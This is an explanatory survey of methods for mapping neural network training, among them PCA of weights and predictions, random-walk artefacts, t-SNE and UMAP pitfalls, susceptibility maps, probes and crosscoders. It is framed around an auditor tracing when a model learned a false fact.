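Weights are a poor basis for comparing training runs because the units inside a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the model's output. Two models that behave identically can therefore have very different weights. For *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers trained hundreds of small classifiers on posts or reviews from different periods and applied PCA to the weights. At first the models clustered by random seed. After the researchers matched corresponding units across the models, the models clustered by period and traced a path through time. Even then, the first three components captured only about 11 per cent of the variance.

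If two models differ in size, their weights don't correspond at all. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) tried to draw the weight paths of several Pythia models, a family of language models with published checkpoints. Each model needed a separate drawing, and the researchers had to rotate one drawing by 180 degrees to roughly line it up with the rest.

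The alternative is to give every model the same inputs and record its predictions. For language models, these can be the log probabilities that each model assigns to a set of texts, which *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses to place models on a common map. To compare this map with the space of weights, the paper blends the weights of three closely related models in various proportions. The 36 blends formed a flat grid in the space of weights, and the grid was still recognisable, without tears, on the map of predictions. This suggests that the two spaces have a similar layout for models that are near each other, but in general a simple path in one can be complicated in the other.

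### One path for many networks

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) made the most ambitious drawing based on predictions. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using 2,296 configurations. These varied the network's design and size, update rule, learning rate, batch size, random seed and several other settings. They saved each run at about 70 points, which gave them 151,407 models after they removed some that failed to train properly.

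Every model gives ten probabilities for each of the 50,000 training photographs. To compare two models, Mao and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance:

d(A, B) = −(1/N) Σ log [ Σ √(a × b) ]

Here a and b are the probabilities that models A and B give to the same class. The inner sum runs over the classes and the outer one over the N photographs. Suppose there are only two classes, and for one photograph A gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", while B gives 0.5 to each. The inner sum is √0.45 + √0.05, or about 0.89, and its negative logarithm is 0.11. The result would be 0 if B's predictions were identical to A's, and 0.51 if B gave 0.1 to "cat" and 0.9 to "dog".

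The map then takes three steps, which together make up a method called InPCA:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of models and put the results in a table with 151,407 rows and as many columns.
2. Centre the table, so that it describes positions relative to the middle of the whole collection.
3. Find the table's eigenvectors, which serve as the axes of the map, and draw the models along those with the largest eigenvalues.

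A map that kept every axis would reproduce all the distances exactly, whereas UMAP and t-SNE, two other popular ways of drawing such data, mainly preserve which points are close neighbours. This exactness requires some axes with negative eigenvalues. Separation along those axes is subtracted from the distance instead of added to it, so a reader can't simply judge distances on the map by eye. On CIFAR-10, the second axis is one of these, and fully trained models look far from the point that represents perfect predictions even though the real distance is small.

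The first three axes capture 76 per cent of what the researchers call stress. This means that rebuilding the centred table from three coordinates per model leaves an overall error of 24 per cent of the table's size, where size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. That error is small for predictions with 450,000 dimensions. With 50 axes, the captured share rises to 98 per cent. For predictions on photographs that the networks had not trained on, three axes capture 63 per cent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they capture about 84 per cent.

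The percentage means that thousands of quite different networks went through similar stages. Most started close to the point the researchers call "ignorance", where every class has the same probability, and took a similar curved route towards the correct labels. The network's design affected the route most, followed by the update rule. Large and small networks of the same design followed nearly the same route, but the large ones went further along it in the same number of updates.

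Mao and colleagues also found out roughly what the three axes represent. They built a new map from only four points: ignorance, the correct labels, an average of models early in training and an average of models late in training. When they placed the other models on it, leaving out those that had strayed far from the main route, the new map closely resembled the original. They interpret this to mean that all the networks learn the same easy photographs first and the same difficult ones last. They attribute the shared route partly to the structure of the data and partly to the common starting point. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a related result for linear models, where the PCA of the training paths can be derived mathematically. The PCA depends on how widely the initial weights vary and on the answers the model has to learn.

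### Smooth curves from random steps

A serious weakness of path drawings is that PCA produces smooth curves even when nothing is being learned and the weights take one random step after another. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows this mathematically.

The reason lies in the number of dimensions. In a space with many thousands of them, two random steps are almost exactly at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have practically the same table of distances. Since the shape of a PCA plot depends only on these distances, they all produce the same plot. For a walk of n steps, the position along component k after t steps is proportional to

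(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

The walk moves steadily from one side to the other along the first component, and crosses over and comes back along the second. Plotting the two components against each other gives a parabola with a clear turning point exactly halfway through the walk, even though nothing happened there.

The shares of the variance are just as misleading. In a random walk through a space of thousands of dimensions, component k holds a share of 6/(π²k²), which is about 61 per cent for the first, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. Finding that two components hold three quarters of the variance in a training run therefore does not show that training followed a simple, orderly course.

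Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the theory by simulating 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. The simulated and predicted curves mostly differed by less than the width of the lines on the graph. They then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. In the middle of training, its path looked almost identical to a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share. They took this larger share to mean that the network kept moving in a consistent direction for long periods. The resemblance was weaker towards the end of training. The network had certainly learned something, since it classified 71 per cent of new images correctly, but the shape of the curve showed hardly any of this learning.

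PCA plots of the weights from a single run are the most likely to mislead, especially when the only evidence is a smooth arc or a high share of the variance. Comparing the real path with random ones solves part of the problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) does this for grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. The first component of the attention weights accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variance. That isn't far above the 61 per cent expected from a random walk, but it was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the values for comparable random walks, so chance is a poor explanation.

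Such a comparison can also give the opposite result. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies the paths that arise when a program compresses text for a language model, which is a much smaller job than training one. It compares each real path with random walks that use the same step sizes in a shuffled order and in random directions. For the smaller models, the real paths needed 82 to 89 per cent as many dimensions as the random ones, so the random walks shared much of their apparent simplicity.

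Mao and colleagues' map is better supported, because so many separate runs share the same few axes. The 76 per cent on its own proves little, since by the random-walk formula three axes would capture about 92 per cent of the stress for a single long random walk. But independent random walks would go in different directions, and each would need its own axes. When the researchers applied PCA to the weights of runs with different random starts, they saw this pattern, with the share of the first few components falling in proportion to the number of starts. The random-walk result therefore doesn't explain away the shared route, but it is a good reason not to read much into a particular bend.

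### When a bend is evidence

A bend can still be real. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) show how to argue that a bend is real. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on numerical puzzles, each with a hidden rule that turns eight numbers into one. The model sees up to 15 worked examples and has to predict the next answer. It can either memorise the rules used in training and work out which of them fits, or use ridge regression, a general statistical method that also works for rules it has never seen.

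The researchers trained 24 models. One had an unlimited supply of rules, and the others had between 1 and 32,768. To draw the paths, they gave every checkpoint the same 512 test sequences and recorded 16 predictions per sequence, or 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They then applied PCA to all the checkpoints of all the models together, a method they call joint trajectory PCA, which places every run on the same axes. They also calculated what a perfect memoriser and a perfect ridge regression would predict, and marked both on the plot as landmarks.

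The first component followed the loss on the test sequences, so it mainly showed how far training had progressed. The second corresponded to the difference between the two methods. With few rules, the models went straight towards memorising, and with very many they went straight to the general method. With roughly 16 to 128 rules, the path bent towards the general method and then turned towards memorising.

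Carroll and colleagues accept that a random walk can produce a turn of this kind. They say they treat theirs as meaningful only because it agrees with a separate measurement, the models' loss on sequences with new rules, which falls while a model is acquiring the general method and rises when it abandons it. This loss was lowest at step 9,200 for the model with 64 rules and at step 14,700 for the one with 128, and the turns in the second component coincided with these minima. If the turn were a random-walk artefact, there would be no reason for it to move with the number of rules and keep coinciding with the minimum of a loss measured on different data.

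Even with this support, the plot is a partial view, because its two components account for only 27.5 per cent of the variance. It also depends on which checkpoints the researchers include. They had saved some at regular intervals and others much more densely near the start, and the curves looked considerably different when they used only the regular ones. Developers often save checkpoints at regular intervals, so an auditor could get a different picture of the same run because of the saving schedule alone.

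### A run as a single curve

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) simplify more drastically in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*. They reduce each checkpoint to one number, so a whole run becomes a curve over time. They first describe each checkpoint by the squared distances between its weights and those of every other checkpoint in the run. Multidimensional scaling then places the checkpoints on a line, preserving these relationships as well as possible.

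The method was tested on a network with about 50,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. The curve was smooth and moved in one direction at a low learning rate, but was erratic at a rate so high that the network failed to learn. Multidimensional scaling is closely related to PCA, and it would also produce a smooth curve from a random walk, so smoothness is weak evidence here too.

Their better evidence comes from pairs of runs. They copied a network's initial weights, changed each weight in the copy by no more than a hundred-millionth, and trained both versions in the same way. At a fairly high learning rate, the gap between the two curves grew exponentially for about 30 epochs before levelling off. Across learning rates, the speed of this growth closely matched the speed they had measured in the full set of weights. The single number had therefore preserved information about how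 sensitive training is to tiny differences at the start.

The method doesn't give a one-to-one record of the loss, and the curve doesn't show what the network had learned. Jiménez-González and colleagues also updated the network on all its training data at once, whereas language models learn from a changing series of batches. For an auditor, the result may be most useful as a warning about single runs. If an invisible change at the start can send training down a different path, a bend that appears in one run may be absent from the next.

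### What a path can show about one belief

A general map of training is almost useless for finding the Brannock belief. Suppose an auditor drew a map like Mao and colleagues' from 50,000 questions, one of which asked for the capital of Veldria. Between two checkpoints, the model's probabilities for that question change from 0.9 for Maren and 0.1 for Brannock to the reverse. The distance on that question is 0.51, but the map averages over all the questions, so the change moves the two checkpoints only about 0.00001 apart. Mao and colleagues could reproduce most of the distances on their map from as few as 50 of their 50,000 photographs. This is convenient for an overview, but it also means the map hardly depends on any particular photograph or fact.

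The auditor can do better by choosing the inputs. They could ask about Veldria's capital in a few hundred ways, including indirect ones such as where its parliament meets, and build the path from those answers alone. Comparing the model with others would also help. *SRFT* (2025) follows fine-tuning by measuring how far a language model's output probabilities are from those of chosen reference models. For Brannock, the auditor could deliberately train two reference models, one to answer "Maren" and the other to answer "Brannock".

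A bend towards the Brannock landmark would then be worth investigating if the results of a separate test, whose questions were not used to draw the path, changed at the same checkpoints. The auditor would also want to see a similar bend in runs with other random seeds.

A plain graph of the probability of "Brannock" at each checkpoint would answer most of the auditor's questions about timing, and it would be easier to read than the path. The path is more useful for showing what else changed. If the answers about other countries' capitals changed at the same time, the auditor should look for a general disturbance, such as a new mixture of training data. If only the answers about Veldria changed, it is more promising to search the batches between the checkpoints on either side of the change. The path can't identify the document responsible, so the auditor would still need the batch records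 and counterfactual retraining.

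## Can maps show a model's representations changing?

A path shows the whole model as one moving point, so a change to a single belief hardly affects it. Other tools draw a map at each checkpoint in which each point is one input, such as an image or a token. They usually map the model's internal activity, and inputs that produce similar activity should lie close together. For the Brannock error, an auditor might collect sentences about several hundred towns and map the activity that each town's name produces. If Brannock lay among the market towns at step 30,000 and among the capitals at step 50,000, the auditor would know roughly when the representation changed, provided the map was accurate.

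### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

Unlike PCA, the two most popular methods for drawing maps, t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018), are designed to keep each point near its nearest neighbours. Both calculate how similar the points are in the original data, then move them around the page to match those similarities as closely as possible.

Yang and Dong (2024), in *Neural Surveillance*, give the formulas for UMAP. The similarity of one point to another is

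p = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here d is the distance between the two points, ρ is the distance from the first point to its nearest neighbour, and σ is a scale that UMAP sets separately for each point. The nearest neighbour always gets a similarity of 1. If ρ is 2 and σ is 1, a point at distance 5 gets 0.05. Points at distances 20 and 40 both get practically zero, so UMAP has almost no information about which is further away.

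On the page, similarity also falls with distance. In the simplest setting it is q = 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance on the page. UMAP combines the two directions of each pair into one value of p and looks for the positions that minimise

Σ [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The first part of the sum pulls similar points together, and the second pushes dissimilar points apart. Because ρ and σ adapt to each point's surroundings, points in a tight group get much the same similarities as points in a loose one, so the two groups tend to have a similar density on the map.

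t-SNE works in a comparable way, but turns the similarities into two probability distributions over all the pairs and minimises the difference between them. Its main setting, perplexity, is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. In UMAP the corresponding setting is the number of neighbours itself.

### Lining up the checkpoints

Rotating or flipping a map doesn't change how well it fits the data, so if a tool draws a separate map for each checkpoint, a cluster may jump from left to right even though the model hasn't changed. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) address this in *NeuroMapper*, a browser tool that shows how a ResNet-50 classifier represents 10,000 CIFAR-10 images during training. It uses AlignedUMAP, a version of UMAP that calculates the maps for all epochs together and adds a penalty when an image's positions in adjacent epochs are far apart. The user can move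 a slider through training and follow particular images.

Alignment can make it harder to tell when a model changed. The alignment penalty keeps each point near its position in the epochs before and after, so a sudden change may look more gradual than it was.

### DeepVisualInsight

*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sets out four properties that a map of training should preserve, and presents a tool for image classifiers built around them. The classifier represents each image as 512 numbers just before it assigns a class, and the tool maps these numbers at every epoch.

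- Neighbours: the images closest to a given image in the 512 numbers should also be closest to it on the map.
- Boundaries: each image should keep the same nearest points on the boundaries between classes.
- Reversibility: converting a position on the map back into 512 numbers should give nearly the original numbers.
- Continuity: an image that keeps its neighbours from one epoch to the next should stay in about the same place.

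For each epoch, the tool trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks. One compresses the 512 numbers to two, which give the position on the map, and the other expands those two back to 512. The tool trains the compressing network with UMAP's loss function. To preserve continuity between maps, it starts each autoencoder from the previous one's weights and penalises changes to them during training. The penalty is larger when most images have kept their neighbours.

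Few real images lie on a boundary, so the tool makes its own by blending two images from different classes. It adjusts the proportions by repeated halving until the classifier's scores for its top two classes are almost equal. The tool trains the autoencoder on these blends along with the real images. To colour the background, it expands each spot on the page into 512 numbers and runs the last part of the classifier on them. The spot gets the colour of the predicted class, or white if the top two classes nearly tie. A point in the "cat" colour on a "dog" background therefore represents an image labelled "cat" that the classifier classifies as "dog".

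Yang and colleagues tested DeepVisualInsight on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). They compared it with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and DeepView, an earlier program for drawing boundaries. t-SNE preserved the most neighbours among the training images, but it can't place new images or convert positions back. UMAP did about as well as DeepVisualInsight at preserving neighbours and at keeping the classifier's predictions after conversion, but much worse on boundaries. For CIFAR-10, UMAP also took about half an hour to convert positions back, while DeepVisualInsight, once trained, took a fraction of a second.

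The results for continuity were weaker. The researchers correlated the share of neighbours each image kept between epochs with the distance it moved on the map. A perfect result would be −1. On the CIFAR-10 training images, DeepVisualInsight scored −0.46, and a version of UMAP that also started from the previous epoch's weights scored −0.45. Much of the movement a user sees therefore doesn't correspond to a change of neighbours.

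In one debugging case, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 after giving 10 per cent of the images the wrong label. In the first few epochs, correctly labelled images moved smoothly into the region of the map for their label. The mislabelled images stayed in the region for their true class until late in training, when the classifier began to memorise the false labels and some of them moved across. A developer who noticed a few points lagging behind could open the images and find the mistakes. But the researchers knew in advance which labels were wrong and displayed representative examples, so the case doesn't show how many errors a developer would find unaided. A list of the images whose loss fell most slowly would probably have included many of the same images.

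DeepVisualInsight is also hard to apply to language models because its maps show a territory for each class. A classifier with ten classes has ten territories, but a language model would have tens of thousands, one for each token.

### What a susceptibility measures

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) mapped a small language model's training differently. Each point on its maps is a token in its context, but the point's position depends on how sensitive the prediction of that token is to changes in each part of the model. This sensitivity is measured by a susceptibility, a quantity from statistical physics that *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for language models.

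To calculate it, the researchers generate many slightly altered copies of the trained weights by a random process that favours copies with a low loss. For an attention head C, they look at copies in which only that head's weights have changed. In outline, the susceptibility of the head for a token is

χ = −Cov[ L(altered) − L(original), ℓ(altered) − L(altered) ]

L is the average loss over all the training text and ℓ is the loss on this one token. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises.

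Suppose there are just two altered copies of the head. They raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 0.2 in the first copy and 0.6 in the second. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. The alteration that did more damage overall did even more damage to this prediction, which suggests the head helps predict the token. Wang and colleagues say such a head "expresses" the token. If the susceptibility is positive, the head "suppresses" the token, for instance by making a different continuation more likely.

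Their model has about three million weights and two layers, each with eight attention heads. Each token in context therefore gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Two tokens have similar lists if the same heads help and hinder their prediction, even if the tokens are otherwise unrelated.

### The embryology of a small language model

The researchers trained the model for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. They took 20,000 tokens in context from each of 13 kinds of text, such as computer code, patents and emails, and used UMAP to map all 260,000 at four checkpoints. They coloured the points by eight patterns: the beginnings of words, their middles, their ends, numbers, brackets, other formatting, spacing (including new lines and tabs), and induction. Induction is where a pair of tokens from earlier in the text appears again. For example, if "the cat"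 appeared earlier, a second "the" makes a second "cat" more likely, and a model that has learned induction can copy it.

The final map is long, thin and striped, and Wang and colleagues call it the "rainbow serpent". They describe its growth in the language of animal development:

- At step 900, the body is very thin and the colours are mostly mixed.
- At step 9,000, the main body still looks scrambled, but a group of spacing tokens has separated from it.
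- At step 17,500, the stripes have appeared. The body is thicker because induction tokens have moved towards one side, opposite the ends of words. The group of spacing tokens has joined the body at one end.
- At step 49,900, near the end of training, the spacing tokens have attached at a second place and stick out from the body as a "spacing fin".

The long axis of the serpent corresponds to the first principal component of the susceptibilities, which accounts for 95 per cent of the variance at the end of training. Most heads express the tokens at one end, and most suppress the tokens at the other. The random-walk problem with PCA doesn't apply here, because the points are separate tokens, not successive steps.

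The separation of the induction tokens is the best-supported finding. Earlier research on the same model used other measures to identify the heads responsible for induction, and found that they developed mostly between about steps 9,000 and 17,500, which is when the serpent thickens. The researchers also checked the thickening without UMAP, and found that the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between the same two checkpoints. The average susceptibilities of induction tokens start to rise slowly at around step 2,000, long before the change is visible on the map.

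The spacing fin was new. It consists of space tokens that follow other spaces, as in indented code. Tokens near the body have a few spaces before them, and those near the outer edge tend to have many, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has developed a structure for telling spaces apart and counting them, perhaps spread over many heads, but they can't yet explain how it works.

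There is good evidence that the susceptibilities change with the number of preceding spaces, because the researchers found the same trend in the 16 numbers themselves. It is less certain that the model counts the spaces. A long run of spaces makes another space easier to predict, so the fin could reflect growing confidence in that prediction without any counting. Disabling parts of the model and testing its predictions after runs of different lengths would help settle this.

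The size of the fin is also misleading. On a plot of the first three principal components, the fin disappears and its tokens form a dense cluster inside the body. Wang and colleagues infer that the information separating the fin lies in the fourth and later components, which together hold less than 2 per cent of the variance. They count this as an advantage of UMAP, which revealed what PCA had hidden, but it also means that a prominent part of the map can represent very little of the difference between tokens.

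### What the other seeds showed

Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different starting weights and a different order of data. The heads that perform induction differ between models, but the maps look very similar. The same patterns lie in the same regions, induction tokens separate from the ends of words, and all four models develop a spacing fin.

The four models differ in how the fin develops. In two of them, a group of spacing tokens separates from the body and later rejoins it, and in the other two it never separates. The researchers didn't investigate why. In the first model, the gap remained when they raised UMAP's number of neighbours from 45 to 125, so it didn't appear only at one setting. Even so, an auditor who had mapped only that model might have described the separation as a normal stage of learning.

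Wang and colleagues mark the direction of the long axis with an arrow on each map, but don't describe aligning the maps across checkpoints. A reader can therefore compare which patterns lie together at each checkpoint, but shouldn't infer anything from how a single point moves between them.

### Gaps, distances and sizes

The most eye-catching feature of a map of this kind is a gap between two clusters, and it can be false. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) generated 500 points from two overlapping groups. The data had only two dimensions, so a faithful map would have been a copy, but t-SNE drew two well-separated clusters.

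To find out why, they added one new point, kept all the others fixed on the map, and calculated where t-SNE would put it. They then moved the new point in small steps from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Between 47 and 48 per cent of the way, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. A point near the middle has two good positions, one in each cluster, and a tiny change in the data can switch which one is better. Points that belong in between therefore end up on one side or the other, and the map doesn't show the overlap.

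This matters for maps of training because a model may separate two groups of inputs slowly. Points between the groups could stay on one side of the map for many checkpoints and then jump across, making a gradual change look sudden. If Brannock's representation drifted steadily from the market towns towards the capitals, the map might show the whole change at a single checkpoint, when one more small shift was enough to move its point across.

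Liu, Ma and Zhong describe a second kind of false gap. With a perplexity of 5, the two groups broke up into many small clumps that did not exist in the data, while a perplexity of 50 avoided this. The finding casts some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that a NeuroMapper user can recognise an overfitted model because the images of a single class split into several clusters. The splits might be real, but using too few neighbours can produce the same appearance.

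PCA and DeepVisualInsight's autoencoder have no such jumps, because both place points by a continuous formula. The autoencoder could still stretch a small difference into a wide gap.

Distances and sizes on t-SNE and UMAP maps are also unreliable. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier tests of these methods and concluded that they are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging how far apart points or clusters are, how clearly known classes separate, or how dense a cluster is. PCA and multidimensional scaling are better for those judgements.

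They then examined 136 papers on visual data analysis. Researchers used t-SNE in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, often for the unsuitable tasks. More than 40 per cent of the papers gave no reason for choosing their method. Jeon and colleagues judged each paper by whether its method suited its task, so the review shows how common risky readings are but not how many conclusions were wrong. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) found similar misreadings in biology, chemistry, physics and business in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, which included a close reading of 71 papers.

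Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why the problem persists. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that looked attractive or was easy to interpret, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything else. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists, two of whom suspected that people prefer pictures with clear clusters. An auditor would face the same temptation, since a map that places Brannock clearly among the capitals would look more convincing than one that places it somewhere in between.

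### Remedies, and who has used them

Researchers can draw the data with a different method, score the distortion, repeat the training with other seeds, or test the finding in the original data. The studies of training have applied these remedies unevenly.

| Remedy | DeepVisualInsight | NeuroMapper | Embryology maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another projection | PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and DeepView | None | PCA |
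| Distortion scores | Averages over the whole map | None | None, but a wide range of UMAP settings |
| Repeated seeds | None | None | Four models |
| Tests in the original data | Only as part of the scores | None | Averages for each pattern, variance along components |

The easiest remedy is to use a different method. Besides PCA and multidimensional scaling, Jeon and colleagues recommend newer relatives of UMAP, such as densMAP, which preserves density, and UMATO, which preserves distances better. But comparing two maps that disagree doesn't show which is right. The spacing fin appears with UMAP and disappears with PCA, and the evidence that it had some basis came from the trend in the original susceptibilities.

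DeepVisualInsight's scores are averages over a whole map, but an auditor interested in one town needs to know whether that town's point is in the right place. Liu, Ma and Zhong offer two scores for individual points. The perturbation score measures how far a point moves on the map when its data changes moderately, and a high value means the point may belong between clusters. The singularity score measures sensitivity to extremely small changes, and helps the user choose a perplexity high enough to avoid false clumps.

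They tested the perturbation score on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. When they gave it photographs of textures, which belong to none of its ten classes, t-SNE placed some of them inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. A misplaced texture scored higher than a genuine member of the cluster about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The score is useful as a warning, but it would miss many misplaced points. Even with all the shortcuts applied, it took about half a second per point on a laptop for a set of 5,000 images. At that speed, a map with 260,000 points, like the serpent, would take about a day and a half for each checkpoint.

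Testing in the original data gives the strongest evidence, and the team behind the serpent has since moved towards this approach. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in a fully trained Pythia model with 14 million weights. They still drew a UMAP map, but call its role "purely illustrative" and found their clusters without it. Their program links each token to its nearest neighbours using the full list of susceptibilities, then looks for groups with many links inside and few leading out.

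The search found 510 clusters. For example, full stops that end a sentence and decimal points inside numbers fall into separate clusters, although they are the same token. Half of the clusters matched features that a separate method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in the activity of a larger Pythia model. The clusters' members also stayed grouped in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Gordon and colleagues studied one finished model, not its training, but the same search could be run on each checkpoint.

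An auditor could apply a simpler version to Brannock. At each checkpoint, they would find the 15 towns whose representations are closest to Brannock's and count how many are capitals. If the count rose from 1 to 12 between two checkpoints, and did so in runs with other seeds too, the auditor could be confident that the representation had changed, whatever the map looked like.

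## When and where did a concept or skill form inside the model?

The auditor could count Brannock's nearest neighbours at each checkpoint to learn roughly when the model started to represent the town as a capital. This wouldn't show which layers do so, or whether those layers affect the answer "Brannock". Researchers have studied such questions by testing every layer of every checkpoint for a concept they chose beforehand, following automatically discovered features through training, and tracking the components that carry out a skill.

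### Probes at every layer and checkpoint

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess purely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked inside its network for concepts that human players use in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

They defined a concept as any rule that gives a number for a chess position. A simple rule gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A much harder one gives the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, assigns to the position. They took many concepts from Stockfish and wrote 116 more themselves, covering things like pins, forks and pawn structure.

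AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 numbers. To find out whether a block's output contained a concept, McGrath and colleagues went through three steps:

1. They took up to 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the block's output for each one.
2. They trained a linear probe, which multiplies each of the 16,384 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the value of the concept. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so the probe had to rely on a small part of the output.
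3. They tested the probe on positions that were not in its training data.

They repeated this for every concept and every block at many checkpoints, in a training run of a million steps. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − mean)²

Suppose the true values for three positions are −1, 0 and 1, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the true values' squared distances from their mean add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. An r² of 1 means the probe's predictions are perfect, and a probe that always predicts the mean gets 0.

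McGrath and colleagues plotted these scores as a surface for each concept, which they call a what-when-where plot. The horizontal axes are the training step and the block, and the height is the score. The surface shows when in training the concept became readable and how deep in the network this happens. The test positions and the method of training the probes stay the same, so a change in height must come from the network.

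For the Stockfish score, the surface is very low for the first 16,000 steps, then rises steeply and levels off at about 128,000 steps. From step 64,000 onwards, r² is above 0.75 after the tenth block, so the network has computed something close to the engine's evaluation about halfway through its blocks. Many other concepts begin to rise at around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. The surfaces from a second training run were very similar.

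The plotted accuracy of the probes doesn't always rise with depth. In the fully trained network, the probes predicted Stockfish's scores for threats and for the balance of pieces best from early blocks, and much less well from later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities in its calculations and then either discards them or converts them into a form that a linear probe can't read. An auditor who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never learned them.

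A high score may not be evidence of learning either. A probe can read how many pieces each side has from any block at any time, and even from the raw description of the board. Blocks can only rearrange the information in that description so that a simple probe can extract it. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained some control probes on the raw input and others to predict random numbers. The height of the surface is informative only where it exceeds the controls' scores.

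Low scores are ambiguous too, because the penalty on the weights limits what a probe can find. Suppose one part of a block marks the square of any queen that the player can capture. A probe with few weights might use only the squares where captures are most common and miss captures elsewhere, even though the network has all the information.

For the Brannock error, the auditor could train probes to distinguish capitals from other towns, using several hundred places but leaving out Brannock and Maren. They would then apply the probes to Brannock at each layer and checkpoint. If the probes on the middle layers began to classify Brannock as a capital between steps 40,000 and 41,000, this would give both a time and a place for the error.

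### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Kendiukhov warned. The auditor's probe might also have learned something that only correlates with being a capital, such as how often a town appears in political news. Testing it on new towns wouldn't reveal the mistake if the same correlation held for them.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and one probe's errors show how a probe can pick up something slightly different from its target. They looked at the positions where the predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score leaves out such captures because a separate part of the engine searches through them, whereas AlphaZero's network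 seems to allow for them. The probe had therefore found AlphaZero's own assessment of the position, which usually agrees with Stockfish's.

Early in training, the number and type of pieces were the main predictors of the network's estimate of who would win. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. This links the concepts to the network's output, but only by correlation.

The simplest causal test is ablation, which usually means setting a component or feature to zero. The auditor could remove the direction the probe found for "capital city" while the model processes "The capital of Veldria is". If the probability of "Brannock" falls, and removing a random direction of the same size has little effect, the model probably uses the "capital city" direction to produce the answer.

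One problem with such tests is that concepts are often entangled. If a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so a researcher can't change whether the opponent can capture the queen without changing other facts about the position. Altering the network's internal numbers directly avoids this, but McGrath and colleagues warn that it may put the network in a state that never occurs normally, and the output may then be incoherent.

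### How a crosscoder works

Probes can also find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limitation. They are networks that learn to represent a model's activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it most.

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint produce separate dictionaries, so feature 512 in one has no connection with feature 512 in the next. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) note in *Crosscoding Through Time* that this rules out a direct comparison. Matching features by similar direction is risky, because a feature's direction can change during training.

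A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

1. A program runs the same text through every checkpoint and records the activity at one layer for each token.
2. An encoder combines the activity of all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, most of them zero. This list, the token's code, is the same for every checkpoint.
3. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which holds one direction for each feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of the feature and adds the results together to reconstruct that checkpoint's activity.
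4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoders to make the reconstructions accurate while using as few features as possible.

In the version that Bayazit and colleagues use, training minimises

Σ ‖a − â‖² + Σ Σ f ‖d‖

Here a is a checkpoint's real activity, â is its reconstruction, f is the strength of a feature, and ‖d‖ is the length of that feature's direction at that checkpoint. The first term sums the reconstruction errors over the checkpoints. The second is a penalty summed over checkpoints and features.

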